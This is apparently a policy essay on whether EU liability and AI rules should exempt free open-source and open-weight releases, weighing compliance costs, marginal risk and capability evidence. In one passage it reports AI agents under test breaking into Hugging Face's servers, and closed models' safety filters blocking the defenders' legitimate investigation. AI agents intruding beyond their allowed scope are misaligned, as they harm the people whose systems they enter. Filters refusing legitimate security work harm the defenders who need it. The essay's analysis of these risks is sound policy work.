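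The directive already has a sensible rule for ordinary products. A manufacturer normally loses control of a product when it puts it on the market, and it can escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist at that time. Losing control does not excuse it from liability for a defect that already existed. If the same rule applied to open releases, the publisher would be liable for flaws in the published files, and others would be liable for their own changes. Loss of control therefore justifies limiting the publisher's liability, but does not obviously justify a complete exemption.

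The directive also allows for the objection that a publisher controls only the files, while the harm often depends on how people use them. Courts judge a product's safety by its reasonably foreseeable use, and a manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under its control. A defender of the exemption can still point to the cost of using these rules. The defendant has to prove the defences, and a volunteer would need a lawyer and perhaps an expert to show that a defect appeared only after someone else modified the code.

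Control does not always end at release, either. Under Article 4 of the directive, a manufacturer who can still supply updates keeps control of the product. The publisher of a free app that updates itself every week has this control and can fix a flaw everywhere within days, while the publisher of model weights already copied to ten thousand hard drives cannot, even though neither publisher charges.

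Another consideration is who knows the software best. Mitchell's *Bottomley Indemnity Developers* (2023) attacks a proposal that users should agree to cover open-source developers' legal costs. He argues that developers are the best informed about security risks and best able to deal with them, and that commercial supply chains therefore use contracts to make suppliers pay for the problems they cause. Choi agrees that a component's maintainers often know best how it works and how it breaks. American courts and commentators do not automatically excuse component makers, and some favour a test that puts liability on whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply.

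Choi also doubts that integrators can do everything the law requires of them. He cites an audit of 1,067 codebases that found open-source code in 96% and high-risk vulnerabilities in 74%. An open-source project may itself rely on hundreds or thousands of other projects, so a manufacturer that checks the components it chose may never check the projects those components depend on.

Still, the person who knows the code best may be unable to protect it. XZ Utils is a free compression tool installed on hundreds of millions of computers, and for years it had one unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin. According to Choi, someone using a false identity began contributing in 2021 and gained Collin's trust, while other accounts pressed him to hand over control. Collin gave the newcomer the right to change the code in January 2023. About a year later, the newcomer published an update with a backdoor, a hidden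 way into the computers that installed it. Andres Freund, a programmer outside the project, noticed the backdoor before it spread widely.

Strict liability would have given Collin one more reason to hand the project over, which was what the attackers wanted. The companies that shipped XZ Utils in their own products had far more money and staff to examine it. They might not have found the backdoor, but they could have paid someone to help Collin. A duty on integrators at least falls on people who can respond to it by spending money. Mitchell's commercial suppliers can do the same, because they charge for what they supply.

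The control argument therefore gives a good reason to place duties on integrators, but a poor one for making the exemption depend on commerciality. A company that sells a downloadable program under an open licence loses control of the copies just as a hobbyist does. Commerciality matters only on the integrator's side, because the integrator's business gives an injured person a solvent defendant. The argument also fails when there is no integrator. Someone who installs a free program at home has nobody to sue except the developer, and a criminal who downloads a model is unlikely to carry out due diligence on it.

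### When a compliance cost stops a gift

Recital 14 rests on the gift-economy argument. An author who publishes software or a model for free may gain some reputation, practice or satisfaction, but other people receive most of the benefit. The author weighs only their own gain against their own burden when deciding whether to publish, so a legal duty that adds to that burden can stop a release that is very valuable to the public. A seller is in a different position because the price gives the seller a share of what the buyers gain.

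The argument depends only on authors receiving a small share of the benefit from their work, whatever their motives. Choi notes that scholars have grown sceptical of the early picture of open source as a triumph of altruism. Many contributors act out of self-interest, much of the code is poor, and a few dedicated maintainers do most of the important work. But even a programmer who publishes a library to impress employers will give up if compliance costs more than the new job is worth.

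Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, describe a similar mechanism mathematically. In their model, one company builds a general-purpose AI model and chooses how open to make it, on a scale from 0 to 1, and another company adapts it to a particular field. A regulator sets an openness threshold, and a developer whose model falls below it must pay a compliance cost. A developer that chooses full openness cannot charge for the model and gains only reputation.

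With full openness, the developer's payoff is εα₁ − α₀, where α₀ and α₁ are the model's performance before and after adaptation, and ε is the value of reputation per unit of final performance. The company that adapts the model improves it until further work would not raise its own payoff, which gives α₁ = α₀ + (1 − c)/2, where c is the cost of running the model. With the invented values α₀ = 0.2, ε = 0.5 and c = 0.1, final performance is 0.65 and the developer's payoff is 0.5 × 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.125. The adapting company's payoff is about 0.38, three times as much.

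If the law also imposed a compliance cost of 0.2 on the open release, the developer's payoff would fall to −0.075, so full openness would no longer be worthwhile. The developer might then choose a partly open release, or none. The other company would lose far more than the developer.

For companies, however, the exemption is also a reward. A developer can avoid the compliance cost by opening its model enough to meet the threshold, so the rule may attract releases that would otherwise have been closed. Qiu and colleagues find that the effect depends on how good the model is to begin with. Developers of strong models tend to prefer closed release, because they can earn a lot from subscriptions and licences without help from other companies. With the values above, full openness stops paying once α₀ reaches 0.45, even without regulation. The payoffs in Qiu and colleagues' model leave out harm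 to outsiders, so it can predict when a rule changes a release but not whether the change is good for the public.

There is little direct evidence on how many volunteers a legal duty would drive away. One small test came when GitHub, the dominant site for publishing code, began to require two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). According to Choi, several prominent open-source developers opposed such rules and threatened to abandon their projects. GitHub later reported that nearly 95% of the code contributors who received the requirement in 2023 had adopted it. This suggests that threats to quit are a poor guide to what people do. But setting up a second login step takes minutes, while meeting a manufacturer's security duties takes months, so the result is weak evidence of how many volunteers would quit over those duties.

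Measures other than an exemption could also keep authors publishing. A government or an industry body could pay for the security work, or the law could give the duties to an organisation able to perform them, as the Cyber Resilience Act partly does with its stewards. Either approach would keep some of the protection that an exemption gives up. But both require someone to choose which projects deserve help, whereas an exemption automatically covers the obscure ones.

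### What open-source software is worth

Estimates of the total value of open-source software are enormous, but they depend heavily on method. Economists usually multiply price by quantity, which does not work when the price is zero and nobody counts the copies (The Decoder, *Study open source and nearly 3000 developers are the digital foundation*). *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), a Harvard Business School working paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, instead uses two datasets, one of open code inside companies' products and one of open code on companies' websites. The Linux Foundation sponsored the paper.

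Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*, explains and criticises the original paper's calculation. *The Value of Open Source Software* first estimated that rewriting all the widely used packages would cost $4.15 billion, using a standard formula that converts the amount of code into programmers' labour. It then multiplied the cost of each package by the number of companies that use it. The result, $8.8 trillion, is what companies would have to spend if open-source software did not exist and each had to write its own replacements. Since companies spent about $3.4 trillion on software in 2020, the paper concluded that they would spend about 3.5 times as much without open source.

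The two figures differ because the second multiplies the cost of writing software by the number of companies that use it. A library that costs $100,000 to write and has 2,000 companies as users counts for $100,000 in the first total and $200 million in the second. Whitacre objects that 2,000 companies would never each write the same library, because one firm would write it and sell it to the rest. In an appendix to the working paper, the total under this alternative is only $177 million. Whitacre concludes that without open source, companies would spend almost nothing extra.

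His criticism of the $8.8 trillion is convincing, but $177 million is hard to believe too. If rewriting the packages once costs $4.15 billion, nobody would do it for customers who pay $177 million in all, so the two figures probably do not measure the same thing. The rewriting cost is the easiest to defend, but it is incomplete. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source* (2024) points out that counting lines of code ignores maintenance, non-technical work and other kinds of value. The rewriting cost also leaves out what is lost when people cannot freely read and improve each other's code.

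For the gift-economy argument, the more useful result may be how few developers create most of the value. According to the abstract, which Willison (2024) quotes on his blog, only 5% of developers account for 96% of the $8.8 trillion. A duty that drove away a few hundred key maintainers could therefore harm the public much more than one that drove away thousands of minor projects. The totals do not show which releases a duty would stop, and they do not separate the work of volunteers from that of programmers whose employers pay them to contribute. Only the volunteers clearly need an exemption for non-commercial work.

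The figures describe software at the end of 2020, before today's open-weight models were released. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says that studies of the economic impact of open-weight advanced models are limited. It relies mostly on signs of use, such as the more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models.

Nagle and Yue studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can send requests to many different models, and estimated that switching more work to open models would be worth around $25 billion a year. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports their results for May to September 2025. Closed models handled about 80% of the text that passed through the site and cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens (small chunks of text), against $0.23 for open models, which reached about 90% of the closed models'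 performance.

This estimate is of what customers could have saved in 2025, not what open models had already saved them. It also rests on a small sample, since OpenRouter accounts for only about 1% of global spending on running AI models, according to MIT Sloan. Customers may since have made some of these savings, because by July 2026 the closed models of the four leading American laboratories had only 23% of OpenRouter's traffic. The estimate and the traffic share are some evidence that open models can benefit people other than their developers. They are weaker evidence on whether the developers need an exemption, since companies with other income publish many of these models.

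### One release, two levels of harm

In an invented example, an author wants to publish a free program that is worth €5,000 to the author and €500,000 to other people. The expected harm is €30,000, for example from a 3% chance of an accident that costs €1 million. The law imposes a duty that costs €50,000 to meet.

Without the duty, the author publishes the program, and the total net benefit is 5 + 500 − 30 = 475. With the duty, the author would have to spend 50 to gain 5, so they do not publish it. The duty prevents an expected harm of 30 but also prevents benefits of 505, a net loss of 475.

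Now suppose the expected harm is 2,000, perhaps because there is one chance in a thousand of a disaster that costs two billion euros. The author makes the same decision, because none of this harm falls on the author. Without the duty, the release causes a combined net loss of 1,495 (5 + 500 − 2,000). The duty stops the release and avoids that loss.

The same duty affects an author who earns money from the release differently. If this author gains 80 by selling the program, and other people still gain 500, the author pays the 50 and still publishes. Suppose also that meeting the duty halves the expected harm.

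| Author's gain | Expected harm | Net result without the duty | Net result with the duty | Effect of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 475 | 0 (no release) | −475 |
| 5 | 2,000 | −1,495 | 0 (no release) | +1,495 |
| 80 | 30 | 550 | 515 | −35 |
| 80 | 2,000 | −1,420 | −470 | +950 |

For the low-risk program, the duty wastes 35 if the author is commercial and 475 if not. That difference is the whole case for a commerciality test, and it is a good argument for small risks. For the high-risk program, the duty helps whether or not the author is commercial. The commercial release still does more harm than good after its author complies, so a security duty alone would be too weak and the law would need a way to stop the release.

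Strict liability makes the non-commercial author too cautious. If a release is worth 5 to its author and 505 to society as a whole, an author who had to pay for all the harm would publish only if the expected harm were below 5, even though society would benefit as long as it was below 505. A programmer with a useful library and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a ten-million-euro claim would keep it private.

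Moving liability to integrators can solve this problem. If the 500 goes to businesses that build on the program, and the harm reaches people through their products, those businesses will accept an expected cost of 30 but not one of 2,000. They will use the safe program and not the dangerous one, and the author pays nothing. But this works only for harm that passes through a business. If the 2,000 comes from people who download the release to attack others, no integrator will weigh that cost, and if the author is exempt, nobody else will either.

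Real cases are harder than the example because nobody knows the numbers in advance. A lawmaker can usually find out whether an author charges for a release, and can guess from this whether a duty will stop it. But whether stopping it is a loss depends on the release's expected harm, which is much more difficult to estimate, especially for a new AI model.

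## The argument that harm depends on capability, not price

Critics of the commerciality test start with a release's expected harm, and they argue that a price reveals almost nothing about it.

### Users, chance and severity

The objection fits in one line:

H = N × p × S

The expected harm from a release over a year depends on the number of users, the chance that any one of them misuses the release or suffers from a fault in it, and the severity of the harm when that happens. Capability limits how severe the harm can be. A fault in a shopping-list app can delete a family's photographs, but nobody can use the app to attack a hospital.

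The two-euro app's 10,000 new customers a year lost €2,000 in total. That could mean that 0.2% of them lost files worth €100 each (10,000 × 0.002 × 100). If 100,000 people downloaded the non-profit laboratory's model, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a €2 billion disaster, the expected harm would be €200 million, even though the laboratory charges nothing.

Price affects only N, the number of users, and a commerciality test exempts free apps even though a lower price increases N. If the programmer makes the app free and five times as many people install it, the expected harm rises to €10,000 and the exemption begins to apply.

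The argument that harm depends on capability, not price, is a little too simple, because charging for a release can also make harm less likely. Buyers leave a name and a card number, which deters some people who mean harm, and revenue pays for testing and repairs. But an open licence lets the first buyer give copies to everyone else, so a price does not screen users for long. It is also least likely to deter the few people who would attempt something disastrous. The point about revenue is stronger, since volunteer projects often lack the money for careful maintenance.

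### Log4j

The usual example is Log4j, a free library that Java programs use to keep logs of what they do. Volunteers at the non-profit Apache Software Foundation maintain it. In November 2021 a security engineer at Alibaba told them about a flaw that let an attacker take control of a computer by getting a line of text into a program's log. The flaw became public in December. By then companies had built Log4j into thousands of products, and many of their customers did not know they were running it.

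S was high because the flaw gave attackers full control, and N was very large, partly because the library cost nothing. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated the flaw, reported in July 2022 that one federal department had spent 33,000 hours dealing with it. The board expected vulnerable copies to stay in use for a decade or longer. It found less exploitation than many experts had predicted and knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure that used the flaw. Much of the known harm was the work of finding and replacing vulnerable copies.

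Log4j is good evidence that a free release by volunteers can cause harm on a very large scale, but much weaker evidence that the volunteers should have a legal duty. The flaw had been in public code since 2013, and none of the companies that relied on the library had reported it. The volunteers published a fix within three weeks of hearing about it, though they had to correct it several times that month. Products that used the library took far longer to fix. The Cyber Resilience Act would now make their manufacturers responsible for that work and give the Apache Software Foundation the lighter duties of a steward.

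"Capability" is also an odd word for what went wrong with Log4j. A logging library can do very little, and this one was dangerous because of where people had installed it. For accidents, reach matters at least as much as capability. The capability argument is strongest for deliberate misuse, which is the main worry about AI models.

### Marginal risk

Some of the harm in the formula would happen even without the release. If a fraudster uses an open model to write a scam email they could have written just as well by hand, the release has added no harm. Regulators should focus on the difference between expected harm with and without the release, which researchers call marginal risk.

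The term's use in this debate goes back to Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They define it as the extent to which open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. The 25 authors include staff of Hugging Face, Meta and Mozilla, which all have an interest in openness, but the method does not favour either side. It has six steps:

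1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk, given the answers so far.
5. Ask how easily new or improved defences could deal with the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues apply the steps to two threats. One is the use of AI to find security flaws in software automatically. Hackers have long had tools for this, and companies already layer their defences and pay rewards to people who report flaws. In early 2024 the group knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated this work with open models. Defenders can use the same models to search their own software, and they have better access to its code. The group rates the marginal risk as low, assuming that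 defenders will keep better access to the best tools.

The other threat is fake sexual images of real people. People already made these with Photoshop and simpler AI tools, but users can now adapt an open image model to depict a particular person, and then someone with no skill can produce the pictures. The group cites several real cases with clear victims. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can withdraw them, and the remaining defences are to act against specially adapted models and to stop the images spreading. The group finds considerable marginal risk here.

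An image generator that runs on a phone is far less capable than the most advanced general-purpose models, so a rule that withdraws an exemption only from those models would miss the clearest harm that Kapoor and colleagues found. The relevant capability is the ability to do the particular harm, which does not always rise with general ability. *Beyond the Binary* similarly argues that the ten most downloaded open-weight models differ so much in ability that it makes little sense to judge them as one class.

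The group applied its steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six left out or only partly covered at least one step. On their own, those studies could not show that open models had added risk, though this does not make the studies wrong or the models safe.

The method also has acknowledged gaps: it cannot account for dangers that nobody has thought of, and it does not weigh added risk against benefits. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) groups those benefits into outside scrutiny, research, wider adoption, and a broader spread of power over AI. These benefits may make a release worthwhile despite some marginal risk.

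### A baseline that moves

A release's marginal risk depends heavily on what it is compared with. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science for governments, also uses the concept, counting the risk a release adds beyond that of existing models and other technologies. It warns that small increases can add up over time.

The combined effect of small increases in risk is easy to underestimate. If each new open model raises some risk by 5% over the models already available, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but after ten releases the risk is 63% higher (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

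OpenAI faced this kind of comparison in August 2025, before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on biology questions about practical know-how and troubleshooting. Open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. OpenAI concluded that the release could add new capabilities relevant to biological risk, and published the model. Gpt-oss added little to what the other open models already offered, but all of them together added a good deal more compared with a world in which such models were available only behind a company's filters.

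A regulator could avoid this problem by measuring every release against a fixed baseline, such as the open models available in a given year. But the regulator would then blame a developer for a danger already posed by models that people could download from somebody else, and blocking that developer's release would prevent very little harm.

### How closely open models follow

The most direct evidence on this comes from tests of hacking ability. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave open and closed models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The tasks ranged from work for a technically minded beginner to work that usually requires an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026, did about as well at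 every level of difficulty as the best closed models from four months earlier.

AISI also put the models into simulated company networks, where they had to carry out a whole attack on their own. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers this weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few such networks. The networks also have no one defending them, so success in one does not prove that a model could break into a well-defended company.

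For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. Other measurements give broadly similar figures. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examines the same Chinese model. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index of general ability. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January, or eight points on this index, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page has a newer result, for GLM-5.3.

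| Source and date | What it measured | Open model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Best available since January | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, whole attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
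| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The table cannot establish a trend, since each organisation uses its own tests. The lag may also be longer than it looks. A comparison on LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones, though some of the private results may come from hosting services that ran the open models badly.

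A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. On one test of turning known flaws into working attacks, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21 out of 100 and Mythos Preview, a closed model from Anthropic, at 57. AISI counts Mythos Preview among the biggest jumps in hacking ability it has seen, and does not predict whether open models will repeat it. In a later joint test by the two institutes, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

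Open models are also cheap to use, which raises N further. AISI estimates that one run through a simulated network costs about $85 with the Anthropic models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far.

The lag gives defenders with access to the best closed models a few months to repair their systems before anyone can download a model with similar abilities. Users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards, so they can use those abilities without the protection that closed developers provide.

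### What people have done with the models

High test scores do not prove harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on this question so far. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had access to a biology laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on tasks that together stand in for part of the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The experiment randomly assigned 77 of them to have the leading closed AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to have only the internet.

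Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core tasks, which was not a significant difference. People in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, which would mean the models made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

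The models may still give novices some help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial does make a very large effect in mid-2025 unlikely, which is useful to know because many people arguing for regulation had assumed one.

The trial is relevant to open models even though no participant used one. The companies' safety filters were switched off, so participants were closer to someone running a downloaded model than to an ordinary customer. Open models have since caught up with the ones in the trial, at least in general ability. On Epoch's index, Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, while GPT-5, which participants received for the last weeks of the trial, scored 150. The result is therefore a rough guide to how much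 open models of spring 2026 could help a beginner in a laboratory, but not to how much later models could help or how much people who already have training would benefit.

Results differ for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models raised beginners' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. Laboratory results most likely differ because the work takes manual skill, which a chatbot cannot supply. If so, the capability argument has more force in hacking, where the whole attack takes place on a computer. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Researchers rather than criminals produced these attacks, but they are the kind of evidence that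 Kapoor and colleagues could not find in 2024.

Most documented criminal use of AI so far has involved closed models, according to *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a September 2026 commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank. In one recent case it lists, OpenAI shut down a fraud network based in Cambodia that had been using ChatGPT for investment and romance scams.

This counts against the idea that criminals need open models. It is only weak evidence that criminals seldom use them, because OpenAI can monitor its own servers, but no developer can monitor a model running on a criminal's computer, so criminals who use open models well would be missing from the record. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes it as unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones.

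### Defenders use open models too

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with advanced closed models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus. The models' safety filters misclassified the investigation as an attack and blocked it, so the company turned to open-weight models. One of these was GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

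Kapoor and colleagues had assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. In this case the defenders had access, but the tools blocked their requests. A filter that blocks investigators and intruders alike hurts investigators more, because intruders have other options.

More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, made a similar general argument in a July letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They wrote that defenders need models as capable as those attackers have. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the related claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and thought the opposite at least as likely. Neither NVIDIA nor Anthropic is a neutral judge, because NVIDIA sells chips to everyone who runs a model and Anthropic sells access to closed models.

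Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told The Next Web that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thinks this is overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, and hospitals can't adapt that quickly. That seems right for hospitals, which often run old equipment that is hard to update. It is less true of a technology company with its own security staff, like Hugging Face.

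The defensive uses are a good reason not to ban open models, but they do little to justify a commerciality test. GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because it was capable, and it would have been just as useful at a modest price. The benefit and the danger both come from what the model can do. A closed developer could also meet part of the defensive need by giving vetted investigators a version with fewer filters, though an investigator responding to an attack may not have time to apply for one.

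The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that open models are not inherently more dangerous than closed ones, and that policymakers should treat security as a general concern rather than a problem with one type of model. It wrongly blames Claude instead of OpenAI's agents for the Hugging Face attack, but its main point is fair. The argument supports applying the same capability standard to open and closed models, and gives no support to exempting a model because it is free.

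### Whether projects without revenue get that far

A supporter of the commerciality test can accept the formula and still defend the test as a practical shortcut. Training a leading model costs so much that projects with no income seldom manage it. If every dangerous model came from a business, regulating businesses would cover them all without the difficult work of measuring capability.

This point has some merit. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 models, which were far weaker than today's models, took 3.3 million hours of computing on specialised chips, worth about $6 million at 2024 prices. The leading open-weight models in Epoch's data come from companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, OpenAI and Z.ai, not from students with a public code repository.

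But these companies give the weights away, so the shortcut works only if the test is business activity rather than monetisation. Z.ai has been listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange since January 2026 and had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI. CAISI judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. A monetisation test like the one in the Cyber Resilience Act could therefore exempt the strongest open model available, even though investors value its developer in the billions.

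Z.ai itself seems to have judged its next model, GLM-5.3, by capability. The weights were going to be free either way, but Abdullahi reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that the company held them back until it had finished its safety work.

It can also be hard to tell whether a model comes from a university or a company. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a newsletter article, traces the GLM models to a research group at Tsinghua University in Beijing, which released the first one in 2021. CAISI notes that researchers from the same university had founded the company two years earlier. Anyone applying a commerciality test to the early models would have had to decide whether the university or the company was the supplier, although the files would have been the same either way.

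State-funded projects are a more serious problem for the shortcut, because they can spend like companies without selling anything. In September 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, which the Abu Dhabi government funds, published the weights of Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, its training used about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In 2025 two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre published Apertus. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which used about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the same rule.

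Epoch estimates that the leading open models of 2025 and early 2026 used between 4 and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, all below the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. Public projects have therefore already used about as much computing power as the companies whose open models trail the frontier by a few months. Neither Falcon nor Apertus matched the best closed models of its time, so money is not the only obstacle. The companies probably had better data and methods. But a government that wanted a leading open model could hire people who know the methods, and it would not need to charge for the model.

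The compute needed to reach a given level of capability also falls over time. Epoch estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and gives it a score of about 126 on its index. The open model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored about 141 with less than a quarter of the compute. If a capability is dangerous, more small projects will be able to afford it in two years than can today.

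A project can release a capable model without paying to train one from scratch. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, adapt it for a few hundred euros of computing, and publish the result under a new name. A hobbyist who does this has made a non-commercial release with most of the ability of a model that cost its developer millions. A pure commerciality test would exempt that release, whatever the hobbyist had trained the model to do.

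## How the EU AI Act withdraws its open-source exception from systemic-risk models

The AI Act exempts open releases from some obligations, but not if the model has systemic risk. Whether a model has systemic risk depends on its capabilities, which are judged mainly by the compute used to train it. Offering such a model as a free download under an open licence does not restore the exemption, though commerciality still matters elsewhere.

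### What the Act lifts from open releases

Article 2(12) excludes open AI systems from the Act, except for high-risk systems, prohibited systems and those under the transparency rules, but it does not mention models. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the wording as of July 2026. If a company publishes a general-purpose model together with an open-source search tool built on it, the tool may be outside the Act while the model is still covered.

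The rules for models are in a separate chapter, where Articles 53(2) and 54(6) exempt providers of open general-purpose models from three duties, two of which are the documentation duties. Under the European Commission's text of Article 53, the technical file for the authorities must cover how the provider trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found. Downloading the weights reveals none of this, so the regulator loses this information when an open provider need not write the file.

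The third duty is for providers from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in writing before they place a model on the EU market, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that publishes an annotated copy of the Act. The representative checks that the provider has met its duties, keeps the technical file for ten years and answers the authorities' questions. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Lifting this duty saves a small foreign laboratory some money, but the Commission may then have no contact in the EU for that provider.

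*Recital 104* of the AI Act explains why open providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers can publish a model without revealing much about its training data or how they complied with copyright law, so openness does not replace either duty.

### Why the relief ends at systemic risk

Recital 104 gives little explanation for withdrawing the exception. It states only that if a model presents systemic risk, its transparency and open licence are not sufficient reason to excuse the provider from the Act's obligations.

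The argument for withdrawing the exception can be reconstructed from the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), which give two grounds for the exception. Open models contribute to research and growth, and a developer who publishes the weights and related information has already been transparent. The second ground explains why the exception removes only transparency duties. But transparency does not address dangerous capabilities, because it helps someone who wants to misuse a model as much as it helps a researcher.

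Public weights are a weaker reason to drop the documentation duties for a very capable model than for a weak one. Test results are more useful to a regulator when the model might be dangerous, and writing them down costs very little compared with training such a model.

The four additional duties in Article 55 are a larger consequence for a provider of a systemic-risk model than losing the exception. They include testing the model and reducing its risks, and the Act has no open-source exception from them. An open developer whose model is classified as posing systemic risk therefore goes from two main duties to eight, and must also appoint a representative if it is based outside the EU. The European Union's Digital Omnibus, which changed much of the Act in July 2026, did not change Articles 51 to 55 or Article 2(12).

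### How a model comes to have systemic risk

Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has them.

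The European Commission expects the level of high-impact capabilities to change as models improve, but the training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations stays in force until the Commission amends it. Under *Recital 111*, such amendments would account for better algorithms and hardware, and benchmarks would supplement the threshold. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the text as of 27 July 2026.

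The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Notification can come before training ends because, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, training takes considerable planning and developers allocate compute in advance. The Commission expects providers to estimate total compute before the main training run, and to keep monitoring it if the estimate falls below the threshold.

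The duties begin when the model meets the threshold, which may be weeks or months before there are finished weights to publish. This timing suits open releases because the developer can still change what the public will receive.

When a provider notifies the Commission, it can argue that its model is an exception and does not present systemic risk. The provider has to supply the evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission agrees, the duties end on the day the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify again if the facts change substantially.

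The Commission does not accept safeguards, whether in place or planned, as a ground for excluding a model from the systemic-risk category. A developer cannot get its model excluded by arguing that it refuses dangerous requests. This is sensible for any model, and especially for one with open weights, because users can train the refusals away.

Publishers of open weights, unlike the leading closed developers, could argue that their best models do not match the most advanced ones, since they trail the closed frontier by roughly four to seven months. The Commission considers how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold and whether the model is among the most advanced at the time of notification, which is a looser test than equalling the best. If the argument often succeeded, open models would escape the duties by trailing the frontier slightly, even though a model that can help an attacker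 remains just as helpful after a competitor releases a better one.

The Commission can also designate a model that never reached the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Annex XIII, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces as *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*, lists the criteria, starting with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the compute used for training. From six months after designation, the provider can request a reassessment if it has new reasons.

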